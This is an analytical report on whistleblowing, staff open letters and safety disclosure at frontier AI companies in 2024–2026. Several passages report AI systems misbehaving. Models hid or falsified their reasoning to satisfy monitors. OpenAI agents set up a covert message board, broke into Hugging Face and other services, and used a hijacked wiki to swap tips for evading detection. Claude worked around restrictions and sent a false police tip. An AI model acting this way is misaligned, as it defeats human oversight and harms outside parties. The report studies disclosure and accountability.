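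Koch (2026) and two co-authors were much less willing to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary published in Fortune on 12 October. They pointed out that OpenAI had signed a voluntary accord with the White House two days before the dismissals. The accord committed it to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and Altman had recently backed giving evaluators the kind of access employees have. They accused OpenAI of policing its safety staff but not its own behaviour. The three help whistleblowers for a living or have worked inside a frontier AI company, so they know the subject well but are hardly neutral. Their main charge also depends on what Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them.

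Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make it look dangerous for employees to explain a company's records to an outside evaluator. Evaluators depend on these explanations, and employees need to know which ones could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clear rules. They also said that their former coworkers were now afraid to speak. This is plausible, but the people saying it had a grievance and no longer worked there. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report is a partial exception, but METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it.

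### The Axios interviews

Seven weeks after the dismissals, more than two dozen people anonymously described what was happening inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models.

The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several people at frontier AI companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

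This is more specific than anything Coxon or Robinson said, since it describes the behaviour of unreleased models. But the article doesn't name the model or test, or give a date, so outside researchers have nothing to examine and a regulator would not know which file to ask for. Leaving out these details probably protects the sources, since few people see any one test.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies as Mills quotes them, neither company disputes what the sources said about the models' behaviour.

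Two dozen sources are much better than one, though they may not be independent. Colleagues who attend the same meetings and read the same internal messages will tell a journalist similar things, including the same mistakes. Wright wrote of complaints from rank-and-file researchers, but Mills describes the sources as people familiar with the internal debates, some of whom were outside the companies.

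Anonymity makes speaking out less risky, but it also removes one reason to believe the speaker. Readers could see what Coxon gave up, but they have to trust that Mills checked who the Axios sources were and whether they were in a position to know.

### Leaving and staying

| Who | Employed there when they spoke? | What they said | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Yes | General warning in a research paper | Lost her job |
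| Hinton | No | General warning | None obvious |
| Kokotajlo | No | General warning, then facts about contracts and a test | Risked almost $2 million but kept it |
| Beiermeister | Yes | Internal objection to a product | Lost her job |
| Coxon | Left the same day | General warning | Unvested equity |
| Hubinger | Yes | General warning and a judgement of Anthropic's plans | None known |
| Robinson | No | General warning | Gave up his job |
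| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Yes | Posts on safety, and for two of them contact with outside groups | Lost their jobs |
| Axios sources | Some | Claims about unnamed models | None known |

The people whose companies forced them out had all been in a dispute over something specific, such as a paper, a product or contact with an outside organisation. Those who made more alarming statements were not more likely to lose their jobs. Hubinger said that AI might well kill everyone and kept his job, while Gebru, who had written about energy use and biased text, and Beiermeister, who had objected to sexual content in a chatbot, lost theirs. This fits the idea that companies tolerate general warnings but react to employees who interfere with a decision or with the flow of information. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and each employer gave another reason for the departure.

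People who leave a company can criticize it more harshly than those who stay. Coxon called Anthropic irresponsible, while Hubinger said it was trying its best. Both may have said what they thought, since employees who consider a company irresponsible are more likely to resign. But employees who want to stay also have a reason to soften their criticism, and readers cannot tell which explains the difference.

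Leaving did not lead researchers to disclose many more facts. Robinson had led transparency work at OpenAI and presumably knew what the company chose not to publish, but his main example was an incident that was already public. Former employees can talk more freely than current staff, but they are still bound by their confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge of the latest models soon goes out of date. The Axios sources avoided these problems by staying anonymous.

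Hubinger gave up nothing by speaking, so listeners may ask why he still works at a company that he thinks is not on track to solve the problem. He would probably give the answer Coxon described, that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. That may be right, but someone with a well-paid job also has a personal interest in believing it.

### Money, new jobs and attention

Wealth can make it easier to leave, because an employee who has already earned several million dollars can live without the next million. But the same employee often has much more that has not yet vested, which makes leaving harder. Hinton was already rich and had no career left to protect. Kokotajlo is a better example of courage under financial pressure, since he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Anthropic's listing should make many more of its employees rich in cash once they can sell their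 shares. If wealth makes people outspoken, more of them should leave and criticise the company over the next few years.

Most critics of AI companies have found work again. AIWI traced the seven people who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn under their own names. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and Jacob Hilton heads another research organisation. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both used to work at OpenAI, are now at Anthropic. Carroll Wainwright left OpenAI in June 2024 and started a new job that August. Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar's current post is unknown. The employees in the American fraud lawsuits took about a year on average to find a new job.

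Competition for AI researchers helps those who speak out find new jobs, as do a rival company and several nonprofits that welcome people who worry about safety. A contractor who labels data, or a manager with no technical skills, could not count on the same reception. The seven signers may also have used their names because they already knew they could get another job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni have less certain prospects, because an accusation of mishandling secrets may worry a future employer more than a record of criticism would.

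Public attention can protect a speaker, as it did when OpenAI telephoned Kokotajlo after three hours, but nobody can arrange it in advance. Kokotajlo's first announcement drew a small audience, and Leike, who was far more senior than Coxon, got about 6 million views for his resignation. Some people also find attention unpleasant. Kokotajlo admitted he was "a bit scared" of the media, and the three dismissed researchers wrote that they would rather have avoided the attention.

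Hinton lost little by speaking out, and apparently Hubinger did too. Kokotajlo appeared to face a ruinous financial loss until OpenAI gave way, and Coxon was harmed, though it is not known how badly. None of them published an internal test report, which could also have led to a lawsuit. The consequences of publishing such a report from inside a frontier AI company are still mostly unknown, because hardly anyone has tried it under their own name.

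### Colleagues who kept quiet

OpenAI's exit agreements offer a rare chance to estimate how many people kept an unpublished fact to themselves. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them. The company appears to have used the agreements from 2017, but the public didn't learn about them until 2024. Even after OpenAI began to release people from them, only five are known to have said they were released.

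Some of the 500 probably had nothing critical to say and signed without much thought. They were also hiding a contract, which is easier on the conscience than hiding a dangerous flaw. Still, the episode shows that hundreds of people, many of them worried about AI, can keep a secret for years when each of them would lose a lot by revealing it.

The visible cases are a poor sample in other respects. Almost everyone named here worked on safety, ethics or policy, or was a well-known scientist. The cases include no engineers who run data centres or sell models to customers, though these engineers may know about different dangers. All the cases come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees of Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may have fewer worries, more to fear from speaking out, or fewer journalists asking them questions.

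If one in a hundred of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees knew of a serious problem that the company had not published, about 53 people would be keeping quiet about it. The public record would still consist of Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's reply and a set of anonymous interviews that name no model, just as it would if there were no such problem.

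## Appeals to AI staff and the open letters they signed

Campaigners have used moral argument, protest and letters for employees to sign together to try to persuade people in AI to speak out. They usually ask people to say what they believe, which leads to general warnings, and very rarely ask them to reveal what they know about a particular system.

### The charge of cowardice

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying in public. They had talked to researchers, investors and politicians about halting work on artificial general intelligence, and repeatedly heard from people who would like progress to stop but thought this was infeasible. These people feared losing credibility if they voiced an extreme view, so they argued for milder policies in public and took care never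 to state a falsehood.

Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They thought many people endorsed these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would stop.

Leahy and Alfour's practical argument is stronger than their moral one. Someone who softens a view makes it harder for the next person to state it plainly. Politicians and others told Leahy and Alfour that they were in a minority, partly because people who agreed with them in private had not said so publicly. Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification describes the same problem. To solve it, Leahy and Alfour wanted leading safety organisations and funders to announce that there was more than a 10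 per cent chance that everyone would die unless progress stopped. Safety staff at AI companies would then repeat the message, followed by any company leaders who agreed. Leahy and Alfour admitted that people who began to speak honestly in public would suffer for it in the short term.

One reader objected that people don't normally call this kind of silence lying, and that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Such a campaign is honest as long as the campaigner doesn't hide the preference for $20, but Leahy and Alfour were complaining about people who hid their preferences. Alfour returned to the subject in *On lies and liars*, and was unimpressed by the argument that the phrase "lies of omission" proves omissions are not lies.

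In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed that people who conceal their views make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. OliviaJ had once made a very similar complaint, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington.

Leahy and Alfour relied on their own conversations, so nobody can check how many people privately wanted a stop. Some moderate statements are probably sincere. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, talked to many signers of the 2026 staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* and said they did not want a pause. Accusing people like these of cowardice gives them no reason to change what they say.

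### The case for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) focused more on whether frankness works. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. He argued that listeners take a belief less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of it. He used "courage" to mean stating the full extent of the danger, not using a more aggressive tone.

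Soares's example was SB 1047, a Californian bill that, as he described it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it, a friend who had helped write it concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill had been too weak. He argued that if people really believed AI could kill everyone, a request for annual reports would look suspicious, and politicians would assume the real aim was to protect established companies from competition. He acknowledged that the veto fitted both explanations.

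Nate Soares's better evidence was the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This suggests that a stark message doesn't have to alienate serious people, although praising a book doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Most elected officials declined to comment, and some praised the book only in private. Most people who worked in AI also declined, so the book's frankness did little to get that group to speak.

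Employees could follow Soares's advice, or Leahy and Alfour's, without breaching a confidentiality agreement, but the advice would produce few specific disclosures.

Nobody has measured whether either essay changed what AI employees say. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which is close to what Leahy and Alfour had wanted safety staff to say three years earlier. But by then AI had become far more capable and models had escaped from tests, and those events are more likely than either essay to explain his statement.

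### Working quietly inside

An employee who says nothing in public may still do good inside the company. Managers are more likely to listen to a colleague they trust than to a critic who has embarrassed them, and someone who stays can see models that outsiders can't. Persuading a manager to delay one release could reduce risk more than a widely read post would. People who advise governments make a similar calculation, since an official who thinks an adviser is an extremist may stop asking for advice.

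Some researchers have influence. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes an Axios report on a small group of elite researchers who were pushing executives towards stronger safety measures and more government oversight. Competition for talent had raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to drop plans for an additional $25 million in political spending as an example of the researchers' influence on political strategy.

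This is good evidence for staying in the job but doesn't much support staying quiet, because some of these researchers had criticised their employers publicly. Their influence probably came from being very hard to replace. Most employees can't rely on that, and even specialists can misjudge how hard they are to replace. The day before the report appeared, OpenAI confirmed the departure of three of its safety researchers.

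Quiet influence is also hard to judge from outside, because the public may never hear that an employee's private objection delayed a release. An employee whose objections keep failing can always hope that the next one will succeed. Leahy and Alfour thought that people who played this "inside game" gained influence while the time left to prevent a disaster shrank. An employee could guard against waiting too long by deciding in advance which test result or company decision would be a reason to speak publicly, and telling a trusted colleague.

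AI staff can sometimes speak publicly without losing influence. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn under his own name and kept his post at Google DeepMind. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 a few campaigners tried to pressure executives in person. Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop its race to build more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

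All three men ended their hunger strikes without getting what they had asked for. Trazzi's request was modest, because a conditional promise would have bound DeepMind only if every rival made it too. But an executive who gives in to a hunger strike may encourage more of them, which is a reason to refuse even a reasonable request.

A year later, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did support a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). There is no public evidence that the strikes influenced them.

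### Three letters from staff

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 with 13 signers, asked AI companies to end non-disparagement agreements that covered risk, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and support open criticism. It also asked them to promise not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

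The February 2026 letter *We Will Not Be Divided* came out of Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to refuse as well. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and they tried to counter this by creating common knowledge. The strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

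*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge.

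| | *A Right to Warn* | *We Will Not Be Divided* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Let employees criticise and report risks | Refuse two military uses of AI | Prepare ways to slow AI research |
| Who would have to act | AI companies | Google and OpenAI | US government |
| Signers | 13 | Over 200 at first, later almost 1,000 | 1,134 on the first day, 1,224 a day later |
| Anonymous signers | 6 of 13 | About half of the first 450 | 267 of the first 1,134 |
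| Identity checks | None described | Organisers verified all signers | Most signers could be checked by name |
| Organisers | Included a former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo | Said they had no ties to AI companies | Had help from OpenAI with the wording |
| Employers' reaction | OpenAI said it welcomed debate | OpenAI's chief executive backed the limits, then the company made a Pentagon deal | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

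The credibility of an anonymous signature depends on how well the organisers verified it. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that the organisers of *We Will Not Be Divided* verified that every signer currently worked at Google or OpenAI. Readers of *Pacing the Frontier* could look up 867 names, and colleagues would quickly have noticed an invented one, but readers could not check an entry such as "Anonymous, Meta". The organisers did know who was behind at least one pseudonym. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon joked that he had signed with his real name but that the organisers thought "Roon" was cooler.

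The letters also gathered signatures differently. *We Will Not Be Divided* had just over 200 on a Thursday evening, more than 450 soon afterwards and eventually almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This growth fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join as they see others do so, but news coverage could have had the same effect by telling more employees about the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than a thousand signatures on its first day. Its organisers must have collected most of them before publishing, so nobody had to be publicly among the first few to sign.

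### Why so many more people signed

The number of signers rose from 13 in 2024 to more than a thousand in 2026. The danger had become clearer, the later letters reached many more current employees, and *Pacing the Frontier* combined cautious wording with support from employers. Three letters are too few to show how much each change contributed, but comparing them rules out some simple explanations.

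A week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The incident very probably drew signatures to the letter, but *We Will Not Be Divided* had attracted almost as many people five months earlier without any accident. Its signers were responding to a decision their employers were about to make, which may be just as good a reason to sign at once.

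Milder wording also helped *Pacing the Frontier* avoid losing potential signatories, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its drafters asked for preparations to slow AI, not for an immediate slowdown, and wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause". They also left out the full extent of the threat, so people who doubted that AI could cause human extinction could still sign. Mowshowitz thought the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures.

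Soares thought the statement was too soft. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and objected to its opening, which said that AI could greatly improve the future but was not guaranteed to. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not begin by praising the better commute it could offer. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated AI research accelerated out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better but supported the milder one because more people would sign it.

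Stark language about danger does not always put people off, however. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. That statement did not require their companies to do anything. *Pacing the Frontier* was addressed to the US government, so executives could sign it without changing how they ran their businesses. *A Right to Warn* would have required companies to rewrite contracts and tolerate leaks in some circumstances. Executives may care more about who has to act on a demand than about how frightening the warning is.

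On the first day, 867 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name, far more than signed anonymously, so anonymity can't explain the letter's size. Anonymity can produce a long list on its own, though. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees, unnamed in the published letter, warned that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the earth, as Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*. Amazon also has far more employees than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a thousand signatures represent a much smaller share of its staff.

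Employers' approval seems to have affected whether people gave their names more than whether they signed. Four of the five current employees who signed *A Right to Warn* did so anonymously. About half of the early signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* were anonymous, compared with 24 per cent of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. An OpenAI employee who signed it took little risk, because they were publicly agreeing with the company's chief scientist.

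Signing rates at different companies fit this explanation. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, used LinkedIn to estimate each company's workforce. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. Amodei signed the letter, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so its staff might have signed in large numbers without encouragement.

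Meta's staff are an exception. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Even so, 62 people from Meta signed the letter, including the company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, though Zuckerberg's disapproval may have kept the number down.

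When company leaders approve of an open letter, more employees sign it, but each signature is weaker evidence of concern. An employee who signed in 2024 had reason to fear retaliation, so signing indicated serious concern. By July 2026 an employee could sign because the chief executive had, or because everyone else on the team had. It is also unclear why roughly 96 per cent of employees did not sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may never have opened the message.

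### What the letters did not reveal

None of the three letters contained a specific disclosure about an AI system. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day as *A Right to Warn*, predicted that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. Kokotajlo made the only specific complaint, about Microsoft's testing of GPT-4, in his interview with The New York Times.

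*A Right to Warn* said that confidentiality agreements prevented its signers from saying more. Platformer accepted that this might explain the thin allegations, but was frustrated that the signers said so little about what safe development would look like in practice. The complaint is fair, since they could have described good practice without revealing secrets. Still, theirs was the only one of the three letters that asked for conditions under which employees could safely make specific disclosures.

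*We Will Not Be Divided* concerned a dispute that was already in the news, so its signers had little need to reveal anything. The lack of disclosure matters more in *Pacing the Frontier*, because its signers predicted that AI would speed up its own development, and their companies had unpublished evidence about how quickly this was happening. Tim Fist, whose criticisms Mowshowitz discusses, pointed out that the letter lacked the kind of evidence about risks and pace that would convince lawmakers.

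Mowshowitz thought it would have been a serious mistake to include such evidence in the letter. A long technical argument gives every potential signer something to disagree with, and few of a thousand signers could vouch for any particular test result. But the same companies could have published the evidence separately. Competition explains why a company would not slow down alone, but it is a weaker excuse for withholding data that would support the company's own request to the government. The best excuse is that the data might also show rivals how far ahead the company was.

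Seventy signers left personal comments on the first day, and a few of these hinted at what concerned them. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote on *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock", even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would make the consequences of misuse significantly worse. These remarks are more informative than the statement because readers know what the signers work on, but neither signer named a model or gave a measurement that an outsider could check.

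### What happened afterwards

OpenAI responded to *A Right to Warn* by saying that rigorous debate was crucial and that it would keep talking to governments and others. Platformer reported that the company also had a new hotline where employees could raise concerns anonymously. OpenAI had already begun to release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements after the press exposed them, so little of that change can be credited to the letter. A company-run hotline also falls well short of the process the signers wanted, which would have reached regulators and an independent organisation. No frontier AI company is known to have accepted the signers' boldest request, which was to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort.

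*We Will Not Be Divided* seemed to succeed at first. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would set the same limits as Anthropic, according to Engadget. But OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In a message to Anthropic's employees, Amodei called OpenAI's account of the agreement "safety theater", Fortune (2026) reported. As a competitor who had just lost the government's business, he was hardly neutral. Even so, the companies had not stood together as the signers had asked.

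Nolan's (2026) *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* reports that in March more than 30 people from the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit over the designation. Later, as Google moved towards its own classified agreement, more than 560 employees asked its chief executive to refuse all classified work. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* explains that they feared harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. Even employees willing to speak openly could not disclose uses they did not know about.

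Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles restricting military work, but it dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. A company can reverse a concession once the protest has died down, especially if no contract or law makes it binding.

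OpenAI employees had much more success in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. The vast majority signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days. One reader of Mowshowitz's post cited this as the kind of staff letter that works, because it put pressure on the company's own managers. The threat was credible because OpenAI could not have operated without these employees. Many also stood to gain millions of dollars if the company remained successful. None of the three letters about risk included a threat to resign, and their signers had more reason to fear for their equity than to hope it would grow.

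*Pacing the Frontier* was aimed at a government that mostly did not want to slow AI. The day after it appeared, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In September, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, and President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not.

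The letter may have made it easier for insiders to speak more bluntly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it in July and wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon signed it six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Both men may have been reacting to the rapid progress of AI that summer rather than to the letter, so their statements are weak evidence that the letter emboldened anyone.

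Some critics suspected that the companies' support was insincere. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that they could just stop, but a company that stopped alone could lose its staff and customers to a less careful rival. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had a better objection. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A state audit law would apply to OpenAI's competitors too, so fear of slowing down alone is a poor reason to oppose one.

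Companies could also have become more open without waiting for the US or Chinese government to act. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and another signer, told Axios in September that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. He wanted it to adopt one.

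## What AI companies disclose about their own systems

Employees of frontier AI companies rarely publish facts about particular models, so outsiders learn most of what they know about those models from the companies. Some companies publish a great deal, but the company that built a model also runs most of the tests on it and decides which results to release.

### System cards and risk reports

A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes how the model did on tests of its abilities, whether it helped with dangerous requests, how it behaved when it had a chance to deceive its testers, and which safeguards the company added. A risk report covers a period of time rather than a single release and gives the company's judgement of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It can include models that the company uses internally and has never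 sold.

Anthropic's risk reports grew out of a pilot covering the models it had deployed by the summer of 2025. Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model would act on its own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. It published this conclusion with an internal review and an independent review by the nonprofit METR.

The August 2026 report covered February to July and ran to 186 pages. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had weakened its protection against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months before anyone there noticed. No outsider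 is known to have spotted the gap, so Anthropic could probably have closed it without telling anyone, which makes the disclosure better evidence of candour than good test results are.

Outside evaluators contribute to some of these documents, on terms the company agrees to. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR had some access to the model for ten business days, but it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

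METR is blunter when it publishes separately. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's case depended substantially on unpublished evidence, and that it had not judged whether the company was right to leave that evidence out. Readers therefore could not tell whether the unpublished evidence would have made up for the weaknesses in the published argument.

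The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes such documents seriously but not literally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicted that if a model technically crossed one of a company's own risk thresholds but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He also expected companies to act when a model was obviously risky but fell just short of a threshold. If he is right, the thresholds don't reliably predict what a company will do.

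### Transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of whether they have disclosed specific information, such as where their training data came from, how they tested the model for risks or how people use the product. In the first edition, in 2023, the highest scores among the ten companies ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

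*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers 13 companies, whose average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. Those two shared nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The fall of 18 points exaggerates how much companies changed their behaviour, because the researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies they had not scored before, including xAI. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that Google, Meta, OpenAI and four others submitted reports on their own models, but the researchers had to prepare the reports for Anthropic, xAI and four more. This may also have affected the results, since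 a company that fills in its own report can point to disclosures that an outsider might miss.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranked Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle. It suggests that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a high one. That would make sense if customers do not assume the worst about a silent company, an assumption that unravelling depends on. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better than the rest, and averaged around five times as many points on questions about how they built their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

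A company can score high on the index without being candid about danger. The index covers many subjects, including energy use and labour, and a company earns credit for disclosing a type of information even if it leaves out its most alarming result. The 2025 edition scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies had replaced several times by late 2026.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

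Incidents are a harder test of candour, because a company has to decide quickly whether to publish something embarrassing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events leading up to this from a talk OpenAI gave. In May, agents discovered they could write files to Artifactory, an internal store for software packages, and began using it as a message board. By the end of the month they had gained indirect access to the internet through it. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, after which OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the agents then found another flaw.

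| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| July, before the announcement | That its agents had obtained Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face |
| About 21 July | The break-in | The public |
| By 29 July | That the agents had also breached other services | The public |
| 5 August | A timeline going back to May | A security conference, and the public a day later |
| 26 August | A full technical report | The public |

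OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because someone had used them in an attack. Hugging Face could have traced the attack or announced it, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret.

OpenAI still disclosed more than it had to. In its technical report, it said that an unreleased, highly capable research model was responsible for much of the activity. It also acknowledged that its product safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The news that other services were affected came about a week after the first announcement,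 and Moon (2026) reported it on 29 July in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*. That delay is easy to excuse, since an investigation takes time and an early guess could have been wrong.

OpenAI's silence about an earlier incident is harder to excuse. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about this until outside researchers discovered it. The company may have thought a hijacked wiki too minor to announce, but other developers would have wanted to know before July that agents were coordinating to avoid detection. OpenAI also had a better chance of hiding the wiki takeover than the incident it published a detailed account of, which another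 company had already noticed.

In a letter to the government on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of a British parliamentary committee on science, asked which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, 2026).

### Claude on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

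In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If the site had not filtered it out, detectives could have spent those two months on a false lead.

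Anthropic revealed that an AI model had written the tip, which it could have hidden because the police would probably never have found out. The disclosure was delayed partly because the company didn't notice the incident at first, so a promise to report incidents promptly does little good without monitoring that catches them.

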